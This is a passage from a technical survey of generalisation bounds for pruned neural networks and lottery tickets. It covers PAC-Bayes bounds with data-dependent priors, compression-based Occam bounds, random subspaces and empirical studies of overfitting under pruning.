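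Sakamoto and Sato also use the bound to interpret IMP, which has no explicit objective. In their reading, training in each round reduces the training risk and increases the divergence only a little, because the weights stay near their initial values. Pruning and resetting then reduce the divergence. Resetting brings the weights' distance from the prior's mean to zero, and with a target density of 10%, each removed weight lowers the mask part of the divergence by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 nats.

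That saving is the same whichever weights IMP removes, so the reason to remove small ones must lie in the training risk. To check this, Sakamoto and Sato pruned ResNet-20 to 10% density. Removing the smallest weights lowered training accuracy by 19.8 points, while removing the largest weights or random ones lowered it by almost 90. After resetting and retraining, the drops were 0.3 points for removing the smallest weights, 8.0 for the largest and 5.7 for random ones. Sakamoto and Sato explain the advantage of removing the smallest weights with a Taylor expansion. Near a minimum, changing the weights by Δθ changes the loss by at most half the squared length of Δθ times the largest curvature, and removing the smallest weights gives the shortest Δθ.

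This reading is incomplete, however, because the bound was no better right after the reset, when training accuracy was 88.6 points lower even under the magnitude rule. The bound improves only over a whole round, and only if retraining recovers the accuracy. Sakamoto and Sato assume that it does, and their figures for ResNet-20 support this assumption.

They find a closer match in continuous sparsification, which learns the mask by training with a loss that also penalises the number of kept weights. This loss approximates their bound if one ignores the distance from the initial weights.

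### The problem with rewinding

Sakamoto and Sato leave out tickets whose weights are rewound to an early step of training. They suspect that rewinding works because it moves the starting point closer to a good solution. But the weights at step 500, for example, already depend on the training data, so they cannot be the mean of a data-free prior.

One could keep the prior at the original random weights and also count the distance covered in the first 500 steps in the bound, or run those steps on separate data. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) describes work on a third option, priors that depend on the full training set but change little when a few examples change. Nobody has shown that rewound weights meet this condition. Frankle and colleagues measured stability to the order of the examples, which does not imply stability to replacing some of them.

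### Fitting the prior on part of the data

The prior may depend on some of the data, because it only has to be independent of the examples used to compute r(Q) (*Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes*, 2021). One can therefore split the training set, fit the prior on one part and compute the bound on the other. The posterior may still use all the data.

With the best data-free prior, the mask's average contribution to the bound's KL term is I(m; D). By the same identity, with the best prior based on the first part of the data, the average contribution is the information that the second part adds about the mask once the first part is known. This contribution is zero if the first part alone determines the mask. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) describes a case in which the bound is vacuous with the best data-free prior but not with the best data-dependent one.

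Hayou and colleagues built a pruning method on this principle. A fraction α of the data, typically between 40% and 80%, goes into the prior. The method has three stages:

1. Train the dense network on the prior's share of the data.
2. Give each weight a keep-probability, using a standard pruning rule. Continue training the resulting random sparse network on the same share, adjusting its weights, keep-probabilities and noise levels. The result is the prior.
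3. Starting from the prior, train the posterior on all the data to minimise the bound.

With n₂ examples outside the prior's share and r₂(Q) for the average error on them, the bound is

R(Q) ≤ r₂(Q) + min( ε + √(ε·(ε + 2·r₂(Q))), √(ε/2) ), where ε = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n₂/δ)) / n₂.

The first term in the minimum is better when the error is low. With no errors it equals 2ε, which is less than √(ε/2) when ε < 1/8. A larger α gives a better prior and a smaller divergence but also a smaller n₂.

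Hayou and colleagues tested the method on a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units for MNIST, LeNet-5 for Fashion-MNIST and ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. Over a wide range of densities on all three tasks, the 95% bounds were within a few percentage points of the test error of an ordinary SNIP network, which has no guarantee. This gap grew as the networks became sparser. Using more data for the prior lowered both the bounds and the errors.

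The most interesting case is ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 97.5% of the weights removed and 40% of the data used for the prior. The posterior's error was 10% lower than the prior's. The bound on the posterior's error was also lower than the prior's measured test error, so no held-out test of the prior could have given as good a guarantee.

These bounds are much tighter than the counting bounds because the mask adds nothing to them. An appendix explains that the posterior's keep-probabilities were not trained for the reported results, so each weight's q equals the prior's keep-probability and the mask part of the divergence is exactly zero. The prior's share of the data determined the mask, and the rest of the data only adjusted the weights. In stage 2 the mask can change drastically without penalty. In a related experiment at 5% density, fine-tuning the keep-probabilities replaced about 97%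 of the weights in a magnitude or SNIP mask.

With the priors used, changing the mask in stage 3 would greatly increase the KL divergence in the bound. A removed weight had a prior keep-probability of 0.0001, so restoring it with certainty adds ln(10,000), or 9.2 nats. At 2.5% density, removing a kept weight adds another 5.5 nats. Swapping 100 of the roughly 6,900 kept weights for removed ones would add about 1,480 nats, which with n₂ = 30,000 could by itself raise the bound by 16 percentage points. In one run, the keep-probabilities were less extreme and stage 3 could adjust them, but they still barely moved from their stage 2 values.

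A linear model shows when the new data would change the mask. Suppose the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, and only the keep-probabilities can change in stage 3. Let w be the value of a weight learned on the first part of the data, and let A be the average product of its feature and the label on the second part. The keep-probability that minimises a simple PAC-Bayes objective is

q = q₀ / ( q₀ + (1 − q₀)·exp(Δ/κ) ), with Δ = w²/2 − w·A,

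where q₀ is the prior keep-probability and κ shrinks in proportion to 1/n₂. For positive w, the weight becomes more likely to stay if A is above w/2 and less likely if A is below it. Take w = 0.1, κ = 0.001 and q₀ = 0.5. If A is 0.08, the keep-probability rises to 95% at a cost of 0.5 nats, and if A is 0.02, it falls to 5% at the same cost. The mask part of the divergence thus grows with the disagreement between the two parts of the data.

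### Two simpler ways to use a split

Splitting the data allows easier options, such as choosing the mask on one half and computing the counting bound on the other. This gives a bound of 0.74 for the LeNet ticket.

The other option is to prune and train on one half of the data and test on the other. If the finished ticket mislabels 2% of 30,000 held-out MNIST images, Hoeffding's inequality bounds its true error at 2.7% with 95% confidence. No bound computed on the training data is nearly as tight for the LeNet ticket.

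PAC-Bayes with a data-dependent prior lies between these options. If stage 3 changed nothing, the divergence would be zero and the bound would be a slightly looser test-set bound. With n₂ = 30,000, the remaining term would be 1.2 points, compared with 0.7 for Hoeffding's inequality.

*How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) compares two guarantees for 14 published results on unpruned models: the PAC-Bayes bound on the posterior, and a bound from testing the network at the centre of the prior. The test bound was better in 13 of them. For a convolutional network on MNIST, it was 1.20%, against 1.55% for PAC-Bayes. For a 15-layer network on CIFAR-10, with 70% of the data used for the prior, it was 15.6%, against 16.7%. The exception was a data set about electricity, where PAC-Bayes gave 22.3% and the test bound was 22.9%.

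With a training-set bound, every example can contribute to training, which matters most when data are scarce. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, 2021) studied data sets of around 30 examples. PAC-Bayes bounds were competitive with commonly used test-set bounds, but the sharpest test-set bounds gave better guarantees.

For the heavily pruned CIFAR-10 network of Hayou and colleagues, the bound was lower than the prior's test error, which shows that stage 3 learned something from the remaining data and that the bound could certify the improvement. The result isn't clearly a counterexample, because the comparison is with a random network trained on only 40% of the data, and they observe that random networks consistently do worse than deterministic ones. A test-set bound for an ordinary pruned network trained on 80% of the data might have been even lower.

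*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) proposes, as a minimum standard, that a bound with a data-dependent prior should be much better than a held-out test of the prior. Otherwise, the bound explains only that the prior already had a low validation error.

Splitting also wastes information, because the final bound depends only on the number of examples left out of the prior. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (2024) offers a remedy. It writes the posterior's risk as

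R(Q) = [ R(Q) − γ·R(P) ] + γ·R(P)

for some γ below 1. The bracket measures how the posterior compares with a scaled-down prior, and one bounds R(P) by the same method using the earlier data. For masks, this might allow a sequence of pruning rounds, each starting from the distribution that the previous one produced, without losing the confidence gained on the earlier data.

### A guarantee for a single network

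A common objection to PAC-Bayes bounds is that they apply to a random network that redraws its weights and mask for every input, and nobody deploys such a network. Its average risk may also differ from the risk of the ticket on which its distribution is centred.

One option is to draw a network from the posterior once and keep it. "Disintegrated" bounds hold for that single network, with high probability over both the training set and the draw. Viallard and colleagues' theorem replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which weighs large ratios between Q and P more heavily. It also adds a small confidence term, about 0.002 inside their bound for 5,000 examples. For Gaussians with equal noise, the Rényi divergence in their theorem is twice the KL divergence. When Q puts all its probability on one mask m, both divergences equal ln(1/P(m)), so derandomising the network does not increase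 the mask's contribution to the divergence.

More recently, Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, try to avoid even the single draw by bounding the risk of the network whose weights are the posterior means. This adds a term that depends on the difference between the mean network's loss and the average loss of the random networks. The term is exactly the amount by which this difference is larger on new data than on the training data. They bound it using the smoothness of the loss and the network, so their explicit bounds do not apply directly to counts of errors.

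If a spike-and-slab weight is kept with probability q and has mean w when kept, its posterior mean is q·w, which is zero only if q or w is zero. The mean network is therefore dense if the mask is still random. If the mask is deterministic, the mean network is the pruned network, but the explicit bounds of Lemire Paquin and colleagues assume noise in every weight and would need adapting to a network whose pruned weights stay at zero.

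Other authors combine many networks into one predictor by majority vote. *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025) obtains guarantees for single classifiers that are up to twice as tight as earlier ones, though sometimes with a loss of accuracy. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) applies disintegrated bounds to majority votes. But a vote over many sparse networks is not one sparse network, so these results do not help certify a ticket.

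The bound of Dupuis and colleagues may be the most natural choice for tickets, because it needs no randomness in the weights. However, its complexity term covers the whole fixed-mask class, whereas the term for a PAC-Bayes posterior covers only the region around the trained weights. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) describes how later work has refined bounds like that of Dupuis and colleagues.

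### What the prior must already contain

Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best guarantee any posterior can achieve depends only on the distribution of training risk among networks drawn from the prior. A good guarantee is therefore possible only if the prior gives enough probability to networks with low training risk.

They calculate that, with 60,000 examples and 96.5% confidence, a simple PAC-Bayes bound can certify an error of 1.5% only if the prior gives a probability of at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹, or about one in 19 billion, to networks with a training error below 1%. An uninformed prior falls far short of this. Guessing each MNIST label at random gets fewer than 1.65% wrong with a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. Even a prior that always sorts the images perfectly into 20 clusters, two per digit, and then labels the clusters at random would succeed with a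 probability of only about 10⁻²⁰.

One network in 19 billion corresponds to 34 bits, or 24 nats, compared with 41,200 nats for a definite LeNet mask. As with the list of random masks, the penalty for the best posterior reflects only how much it narrows the choice to reach the good networks. But this posterior is hard to compute, and nobody knows whether a spike-and-slab prior centred on random weights gives good networks anywhere near the required probability.

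Data-dependent priors meet the requirement by being trained on part of the data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues object that the prior then has to generalise before the bound is computed, so PAC-Bayes "witnesses generalisation rather than providing insight". The objection applies to the bounds of Hayou and colleagues for pruned networks, which show that a mask found on part of the data works on the rest but don't explain why.

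*Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) is more favourable and endorses the view that PAC-Bayes can explain puzzling behaviour in deep learning, such as networks that fit noise and still predict well. The explanation is that the bounds are tighter for flexible models with a mild preference for simple, compressible solutions. The critics agree that the posterior can do much better than the prior. In one of their examples, the prior gives equal probability to two predictors, one perfect and one wrong half the time. The prior's average error is 25%, but 500 examples are enough to certify that the posterior's error is at most 6.2%.

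Picard-Weibel and colleagues disagree with *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* mainly about what explains its tight bounds. They accept that the paper obtained these bounds with a prior that used no training data and favoured compressible networks, but they credit this success to the idea that compressible networks generalise, not to PAC-Bayes theory itself.

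## How tight are the bounds for networks that have been pruned and compressed?

The 71% bound on the LeNet ticket's error comes from a crude description of the network, which treats all masks of the same density as equally likely and uses five bits for every kept weight. A compression program can exploit regularities that this description misses, and the size of any file it produces also gives a bound.

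### From a short file to a guarantee

The Occam bound applies to a network trained in any way, then pruned and saved with rounded weights in a file format chosen before seeing the data. The format is a code fixed in advance, so the description length in the bound is the length of the file, b bits or b·ln 2 nats. The file must contain everything about the network that came from the data, including the positions of the kept weights.

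For a network without training errors, the sharper form of the bound is

R(f) ≤ 1 − exp(−b·ln 2 / n),

if we ignore the small confidence term. With 60,000 training images, a file of 10,000 bits guarantees an error of at most 11%, one of 50,000 bits gives 44%, and one of 100,000 bits gives 69%.

Sanjeev Arora and colleagues brought this argument to deep learning in 2018. Guha, Dubey and Huo (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for MBP via Sparse Matrix Sketching*, restate their theorem. Suppose a smaller network g reproduces the outputs of a trained network f on every training example to within γ, and g has q parameters that each take one of r values. Then, with high probability, the true error of g is at most

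(share of training examples that f fails to classify correctly by a margin of γ) + O( √(q·log r / n) ).

The smaller network can also use a fixed string, such as random numbers drawn before training. Arora and colleagues compressed their networks with random projections instead of pruning, so they had no mask to describe.

### Pruned files for MNIST and ImageNet

Pruning entered the argument with Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (a different group from the Zhou and colleagues who studied supermasks). They ran standard compression methods on trained networks and measured the resulting files. Each file has three parts:

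- S, the positions of the kept weights
- C, a codebook listing the r values that a weight may take
- Q, a list saying which codebook value each kept weight has.

For the pruned network (0.8, 0, 0, −1.2), the positions of the kept weights are S = {1, 4}, the values they take are C = {0.8, −1.2}, and Q = (1, 2) records which value in C each kept weight takes. If C has r values, listing Q takes log₂ r bits per kept weight, rounded up.

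Their theorem improves on the plain file size by using the fact that trained networks tolerate small changes to their weights. The posterior adds Gaussian noise to every kept weight. The prior is a mixture with one Gaussian component for each network that the format can express, weighted by the length of its file. The divergence between them is at most

(bits for S + bits for C + k·⌈log₂ r⌉)·ln 2 + (a small term for the file's length) + Σ KL( N(cᵢ, σ²) ‖ Σⱼ N(cⱼ, τ²) ).

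The last sum runs over the kept weights. N(c, σ²) is a Gaussian with mean c and variance σ², cᵢ is the codebook value of weight i, and the inner sum covers the whole codebook. The inner sum is not divided by r, so its total probability exceeds 1, and the term is negative when the noise around one codebook value overlaps with neighbouring values. For example, if the noise makes four values practically interchangeable, the two bits that distinguish them drop out of the bound.

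| | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Network | LeNet-5 | MobileNet 0.5 |
| Density | 1.5% | 33% |
| Bits per kept value | 4 | 5 or 6 |
| Compressed file | 8.1 KB | 452 KB |
| Saved by tolerance to noise | 1.88 KB | 102 KB |
| Effective size | 6.23 KB | 350 KB |
| 95% bound on the error | 46% | 96.5% |

(One KB here is 8,192 bits.) The ImageNet bound was the first non-vacuous one for that task, meaning that it was below the 99.9% error rate of random guessing among 1,000 classes. If an answer counts as correct when any of the network's five best guesses is right, the bound on the error rate is 89%. The network classified 67% of the training images correctly, and 65% with noise added to its weights.

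On MNIST, the mask takes up more than half of the compressed file whose size determines the bound. About 6,500 of LeNet-5's 431,000 weights remain after pruning, and their values take 25,900 of the file's 66,400 bits. The codebooks take about 2,000 bits if they store 32-bit numbers, which leaves 38,400 bits for the positions of the remaining weights. This is less than the 48,400 bits the counting formula gives, probably because some layers are much sparser than others.

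Tolerance to noise saves 15,400 bits, or 2.4 of the 4 bits per value, but none on the positions, because the noise affects only the weights that remain. The positions' share therefore rises from 58% of the file to 75% of the effective size. If this mask had been fixed before seeing the data, the bound would count only the other 12,600 bits and would guarantee an error of at most about 14% for a network without training errors. The same formula gives 45% for the full effective size, close to the published 46%.

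At 33% density, recording the position of each kept weight takes about 2.8 bits, so the mask is only about a third of the ImageNet file. ImageNet is difficult because the networks have so many weights. Zhou and colleagues could not get non-vacuous bounds for AlexNet or VGG-16, which have 61 and 128 million parameters, so they turned to architectures designed to be small. Other researchers had already compressed one of these, SqueezeNet, to 0.47 MB, and that file size alone gives an error bound of 98.6%.

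Zhou and colleagues estimate that an ImageNet network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy would need an effective size of about 30 KB to give a sharp bound. The bound on its error would then be about 32%, compared with a true error of 30%. At 1% density with 4-bit values, 30 KB can hold only about 20,000 weights.

### Networks that overfit compress less

A network that has memorised its training set cannot, on average, be compressed to a small file. Zhou and colleagues prove this by drawing examples in pairs and tossing a coin to choose which example of each pair to train on, a setup that Steinke and Zakynthinou later used to define conditional mutual information. If the network makes no training errors, any example it mislabels must come from outside the training set. The more errors it makes on new data, the more of the coin tosses can be inferred from its mistakes, and the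 compressed file must be large enough to hold that information.

For a procedure that always reaches zero training error and has an average true error of R, their theorem says that the entropy of the trained network is at least

n·[ 1 − (1 − R/2)·h( 1/(2 − R) ) ] bits,

where h is the binary entropy. With 60,000 examples this is about 600 bits if R is 2% and 45,500 bits if R is 90%. No code can have an average length below the entropy.

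The supplement to *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) gives a stronger argument for purely random labels. A network that reproduces all the labels is a description of them, and almost no random list of labels has a description much shorter than the list. If the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 are random, they take 166,000 bits, or 20.3 KB, so a network that fits them must be at least about that long. Converted to nats and divided by n, this length is ln 10, which gives a bound of 1 − 1/10 = 90%, the error of random guessing. The true CIFAR-10 labels can be compressed much further, to 8.6 KB for the paper's best network plus the bits needed to correct its predictions.

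Zhou and colleagues also tested the link between overfitting and pruning. They trained 56-layer ResNets on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the share of random labels ranging from 0% to 100%. Every network reached 100% training accuracy and could lose half its weights with almost no effect on that accuracy, even when all the labels were random. The networks with more random labels deteriorated faster only beyond 50% sparsity. Keeping training accuracy after moderate pruning is therefore not evidence that a network generalises.

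### Replacing the mask with a random subspace

The positions take up most of the MNIST description, so a method that has no positions to list could be much cheaper. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* describes such a method. The network's p weights are

θ = θ₀ + A·v,

where θ₀ holds random initial weights, A is a random matrix with p rows and d columns, and v is a list of d numbers. A seed fixed in advance generates θ₀ and A, and training adjusts only v. Every number in v affects many weights at once, so the final network is dense even though d may be far smaller than p.

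The method then rounds the numbers in v to L learned levels and encodes common levels with fewer bits. The file takes at most about

d·H + L·(16 + ⌈log₂ d⌉) + 2 bits,

where H is the entropy of the levels' frequencies. For MNIST, d is 1,000 and L is 7, which gives at most 2,990 bits. Trying several values of d, L and the learning rate adds only a few bits, because the file just has to state which combination won.

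The supplement compares this method with standard iterative pruning followed by the same kind of rounding and encoding. None of these bounds uses a prior fitted to the data.

| Data set | Density after pruning | Pruned size | Bound with pruning | Subspace size | Bound with subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.2% | 6.5 KB | 47.9% | 0.4 KB | 11.6% |
| FashionMNIST | 3.0% | 3.5 KB | 54.9% | 0.8 KB | 32.8% |
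| SVHN (house numbers) | 1.2% | 4.3 KB | 74.4% | 1.3 KB | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.9% | 57.8 KB | 100.0% | 1.2 KB | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.9% | 50.7 KB | 99.9% | 4.1 KB | 94.6% |

On MNIST, most of the improvement comes from the missing positions. If the LeNet-5 has 431,000 weights, as in the earlier experiment, its mask takes about 40,000 of the 53,000 bits. Without those bits, the pruned network's bound would be about 16%.

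For CIFAR-10, by contrast, the mask takes at most 8 KB of the 57.8 KB, since the network has only roughly 60,000 weights, slightly more than the number of training images. The bound would be vacuous even if storing the mask took no space. Pruning stopped at 47.9% density because accuracy dropped sharply beyond that point, and this left too many weights to describe.

More aggressive pruning of a larger network might have given a tighter bound. The IMP ticket that Arora and Teuscher found in a ResNet-20 at 1.44% density has about 3,900 weights and a test accuracy of 80.9%. If 4-bit values preserve that accuracy and the training error is no higher than the test error, the ticket takes 45,600 bits to describe and the error bound is about 73%. With a mask fixed in advance, the bound would be 51%, which is better than the subspace result. So for CIFAR-10, when pruning goes far enough, whether it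 beats the subspace method again depends on whether the mask is fixed in advance or chosen from the data.

The networks with tighter bounds are also less accurate. The published sizes and bounds imply that the compressed subspace network mislabels about 4% of the MNIST training images and about a third of the CIFAR-10 ones. On ImageNet, the method reduced the compressed size to 46.3 KB, 87% smaller than the pruned MobileNet, but the bound fell only from 96.5% to 93.5% (the paper's text gives 94.1%). These figures imply a training error of about 73%, compared with 35% for the pruned network. Searching for the best bound produced a shorter file but many more training errors.

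Starting from pretrained weights instead of θ₀ improves this trade-off. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, the CIFAR-10 bound fell to 35.1%, and the implied training error was about 14%.

The paper also reports bounds of 1.4% on MNIST and 16.6% on CIFAR-10 using priors trained on part of the target data. The best bounds came from setting d to zero, so these in effect evaluate the prior on held-out data.

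### Can sketching make the positions cheaper?

Guha and colleagues keep the mask but try to describe sparse weight matrices more efficiently. Their method, matrix sketching, turns a large sparse matrix X into a small dense matrix Y = A·X·Bᵀ, where A and B are random matrices of zeros and ones drawn in advance. Many matrices give the same Y, but if the nonzero entries of X are spread evenly over its rows and columns, X is very likely to be the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. One can then recover X from Y, so the bound needs to count only the entries of Y.

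They analyse a randomised version of magnitude pruning. It assumes that trained weights follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance Ψ, and removes a weight of size w with probability exp(−w²/(cΨ)), so small weights are the most likely to go. The constant c sets the density, which is 1 − √(c/(c + 2)). A value of 26 gives about 3.6%. The weights on the diagonal of each matrix always stay, which the sketching theorem requires. The resulting bound on the gap is of order

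√( Σ 3λ·ρ·d₁·d₂·log²(max(d₁, d₂))·log(1/s) / n ),

where the sum runs over layers of size d₁ × d₂, ρ is the density, s is the rounding step and λ is a factor above 1 that controls the probability of failure.

Guha and colleagues consider counting the possible masks and weight values directly as a baseline, but reject it because the number of sparse matrices grows combinatorially. The bound depends only on the logarithm of that number, which is at most k·ln(e/ρ) for k kept weights at density ρ. For LeNet at 3.6% density with 5-bit values, direct counting needs 4.3 nats per kept weight for the position and 3.5 for the value. Their sketch multiplies the nats for the value by log² 784, or about 44, which gives 154 nats before the factor 3λ is applied. The direct count therefore appears to give a much tighter bound, although both results leave some constants unspecified.

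The experiments used five-layer networks. On MNIST, with 784 units per hidden layer, the sketching bound was about 43, or 4,300% error, while the true generalisation error was about 2%. On CIFAR-10 the bound was about 108. (The paper plots logarithms, which its reported ratios imply are natural.) The best of three older bounds based on weight norms was more than 2,000 times larger on MNIST, but Guha and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is also vacuous. The sketching bound grew about fivefold as the hidden layers widened from 500 to 2,500 units, although the true error barely changed.

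Guha and colleagues also apply sketching to lottery tickets, using the existence theorem of Malach and colleagues. The resulting bound depends on the size of the small target network multiplied by the squared logarithm of the large network's width. The theorem is about supermasks, although Guha and colleagues present the bound as a result about iterative pruning. Iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) may return a mask with a longer description.

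### Does a good compressor have to prune?

The success of random subspaces seems to conflict with *An Information-Theoretic Justification for Model Pruning*, in which Isik, Weissman and No conclude that any good compression algorithm must include pruning, explicitly or implicitly. They use rate-distortion theory, the study of how few bits are needed to describe something within a given error. Their measure of error reflects how much compression changes the network's output. A pruning method derived from this analysis outperformed the relevant baselines on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

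The two results concern different problems. Isik and colleagues start with a trained network and try to preserve its behaviour. For a generalisation bound, the compressed network needs only a short description and a low training error, and does not have to resemble any other network. The subspace method therefore trains only within a set of networks that already have short descriptions. Each weight also defaults to a random initial value instead of zero, so a weight that carries no information from the data does not have to be removed. Pruning may well be necessary for compressing a given network and still be a poor way to obtain a tight bound.

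Compression bounds also assume that a good compressor exists. El Cheairi, Gamarnik and Mazumder (2025) point this out in *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons* and prove that a constant fraction of a wide trained network's weights can be removed with little loss in performance. Their algorithm repeatedly replaces a weight with a random value whose average is the original weight. The first-order effect on the loss therefore averages to zero, and the algorithm uses the second-order effect to choose the weight that is safest to replace. Since the resulting random sparse networks do well on average, at least one of them must do well. The theorem makes no assumptions about the data.

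In simulations by El Cheairi and colleagues, the error from pruning at a fixed density shrank as the network got wider. This does not improve the generalisation bound, because at a fixed density the number of kept weights grows with the network, and the compressed file grows with it. For the bound to stay constant as width increases, the density would have to fall at least as fast as the number of weights rises. Random subspaces have a milder form of the same problem. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* reports that wider networks compress by a larger factor, but their compressed size still rises slowly. The bound is therefore tighter for small networks, although larger ones tend to generalise better.

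### Language models

Wilson reports that compression bounds have also become non-vacuous for language models, some with billions of weights. The method is the same but uses the average training loss instead of the training error. It does not require a mask.

The theory needed several changes to cover language models. Their usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token (a word or part of a word). It has no upper limit, but Hoeffding's inequality requires a bounded loss. Tokens in the same text also depend on each other, so they are not independent examples.

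A large compressed model can still have a tight generalisation bound if there is enough data. Suppose a model has one billion weights of 4 bits each and was trained on 10¹² independent examples, with a loss between 0 and 1. Its file has 4 billion bits, or 2.8 billion nats, and the bound on the generalisation gap is 3.7 percentage points. Removing half the weights lowers the bound to 2.6 points if the mask is fixed in advance and to 3.2 if it is chosen from the data, so with this much data per weight, the billion-bit mask adds only 0.6 points. Real tokens are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the proportions.

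### The network before compression

A compression bound limits the error of the compressed network, but researchers usually want to explain why the large original generalises. Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura (2019), in *Compression Based Bound for Non-Compressed Network*, raise this objection against earlier compression bounds, including that of Zhou and colleagues. Even if the original network f and its compressed version g give similar outputs on the training data, they could differ on new data, because f comes from a large class. The obvious way to rule this out makes the bound depend on the complexity of that class again.

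Suzuki and colleagues split the generalisation gap of f into two parts:

gap(f) = gap(g) + [ gap(f) − gap(g) ].

The first part depends only on the small class that contains g. For the second part, they consider only pairs of networks whose outputs are close to each other. Differences between such pairs have little room to vary, so their average on the training data stays near their average on new data. Leaving out terms that they expect to be smaller, the result is

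true loss of f ≤ training loss of f + O( complexity of the small class + ‖f − g‖ₙ/√n + 1/√n ),

where ‖f − g‖ₙ is the root-mean-square difference between the two networks' outputs on the training examples. The difference enters divided by √n. At n = 60,000, a difference of 0.1 contributes 0.0004 before constants, whereas in the usual bound for g it would add the full 0.1.

The class of pruned networks with L layers and at most k nonzero weights, in any positions, has complexity of order √(L·k·log n/n). For the LeNet ticket this is about 2.3 before constants, so it gives no useful guarantee for either network. Suzuki and colleagues derive rates but do not compute bounds for particular trained networks.

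The method of Suzuki and colleagues also needs a restriction on the original network. If f can be any network with the full architecture, the terms left out of the formula depend on the total number of weights, which can exceed n. They therefore assume that the weight matrices are close to low rank, so a few directions account for most of their effect. The bound then depends on the number of units instead of the number of weights. For LeNet that is about 1,200 (counting the inputs) instead of 266,200. Nobody has shown that closeness to a sparse network on the training data is enough by itself.

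The objection is less serious for lottery tickets, because the sparse network is the one whose performance is in question. The bound applies to the ticket with rounded weights, but one can use that version. The objection is more serious for the random-subspace networks, since an ImageNet network that mislabels about 73% of its training images is a poor substitute for the networks whose success the bounds are meant to explain.

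## Do pruned networks overfit in practice?

A network's generalisation gap cannot exceed its true error, so a pruned network's test error is an approximate upper limit on its gap, even if nobody reports the training error. This limit is low for networks trained on correct labels.

Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, pruned five image classifiers in rounds and chose each network's density by its error on validation images. Their pruned LeNet mislabelled 1.8% of MNIST test images, compared with 2.1% for the full network. The gap between its training and test error was therefore at most about 1.8 percentage points, whereas the best counting bound for the LeNet ticket allows a gap of 71 points. On CIFAR-10, pruning lowered the test error of VGG-16 from 6.6% to 5.9% and that of ResNet-20 from 8.2% to 7.7%.

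VGG-16 pruned to a density of 0.9% and ResNet-20 pruned to 17% still had a lower test error than their unpruned versions, even though their training loss was higher. This is the opposite of overfitting, in which training loss falls while test error rises.

Some recent results at extreme sparsity are less favourable. In *DADP* (2026), a network with more than 98% of its weights removed kept a training accuracy of 99.53%, but its test accuracy fell from 97.69% to 96.94% and its test loss more than doubled. The gap between training and test accuracy was still only 2.6 points. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) studied regression networks. Light pruning slightly improved those with 10,000 weights but not those with 200,000, which showed no sign of overfitting before pruning.

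The gap between training and test accuracy is larger when networks are trained without the usual safeguards against overfitting. In *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019) trained networks on CIFAR-10 without weight decay or data augmentation, and all of them reached 100% training accuracy. An unpruned VGG-11 had a test accuracy of 85.2%, a gap of 14.8 points. A ResNet-18 with 46% of its weights removed had a gap of about 12 points.

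### Wrong labels

Memorising wrong labels cannot help a network on new data. Jin and colleagues replaced between 5% and 60% of the training labels with random wrong ones and tested on correct labels. With 60% wrong labels, the full VGG-16 had a test error of 62.7%, and the best pruned version had 25.3%.

A generalisation bound here covers new images with the same share of wrong labels. If a label is wrong with probability η, and the nine wrong labels are equally likely, a network with error e on correct labels has an error on noisy ones of

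(1 − e)·η + e·(1 − η/9).

At η = 15%, the full VGG-16 had an error of 17.5% on correct labels and therefore 29.6% on noisy ones. Its average training loss was 0.06 on the mislabelled images and 0.03 on the others. Each misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the network misclassified at most about 5% of the training set. Its generalisation gap was therefore at least about 24 percentage points.

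The pruned VGG-16 had a loss of 3.28 on the mislabelled images, which corresponds to giving the wrong label a probability of about 4%. Its calculated error on new noisy labels is 25.4%. If it disagreed with nearly all the wrong labels in the training set, its training error was at least about 15%, so the gap between the two errors was at most about 10 points.

### Sparse double descent

Pruning does not reduce overfitting steadily. As dense networks grow, their test error often falls, rises around the size at which they can just fit the training set, and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. He, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Double Descent*, found the mirror image when pruning networks trained on noisy labels. They used LeNet-300-100 on MNIST, ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ResNet-101 on TinyImageNet, with 20% to 80% of the labels corrupted. As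 sparsity increased, the networks went through four phases:

1. In the light phase, the pruned network performs about as well as the full one.
2. In the critical phase, it still fits nearly all the training labels, but its test accuracy falls.
3. In the sweet phase, usually above 90% sparsity, it can no longer fit the wrong labels, and its test accuracy rises.
4. In the collapsed phase, it has too few weights left, and both accuracies fall.

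In the critical phase, pruning makes overfitting worse. This also happens with random pruning, so it does not require a mask that contains information about the data. Jin and colleagues saw a related effect in ResNet-20, where pruned networks with more than 10% of their weights left fitted the wrong labels slightly better than the full network did.

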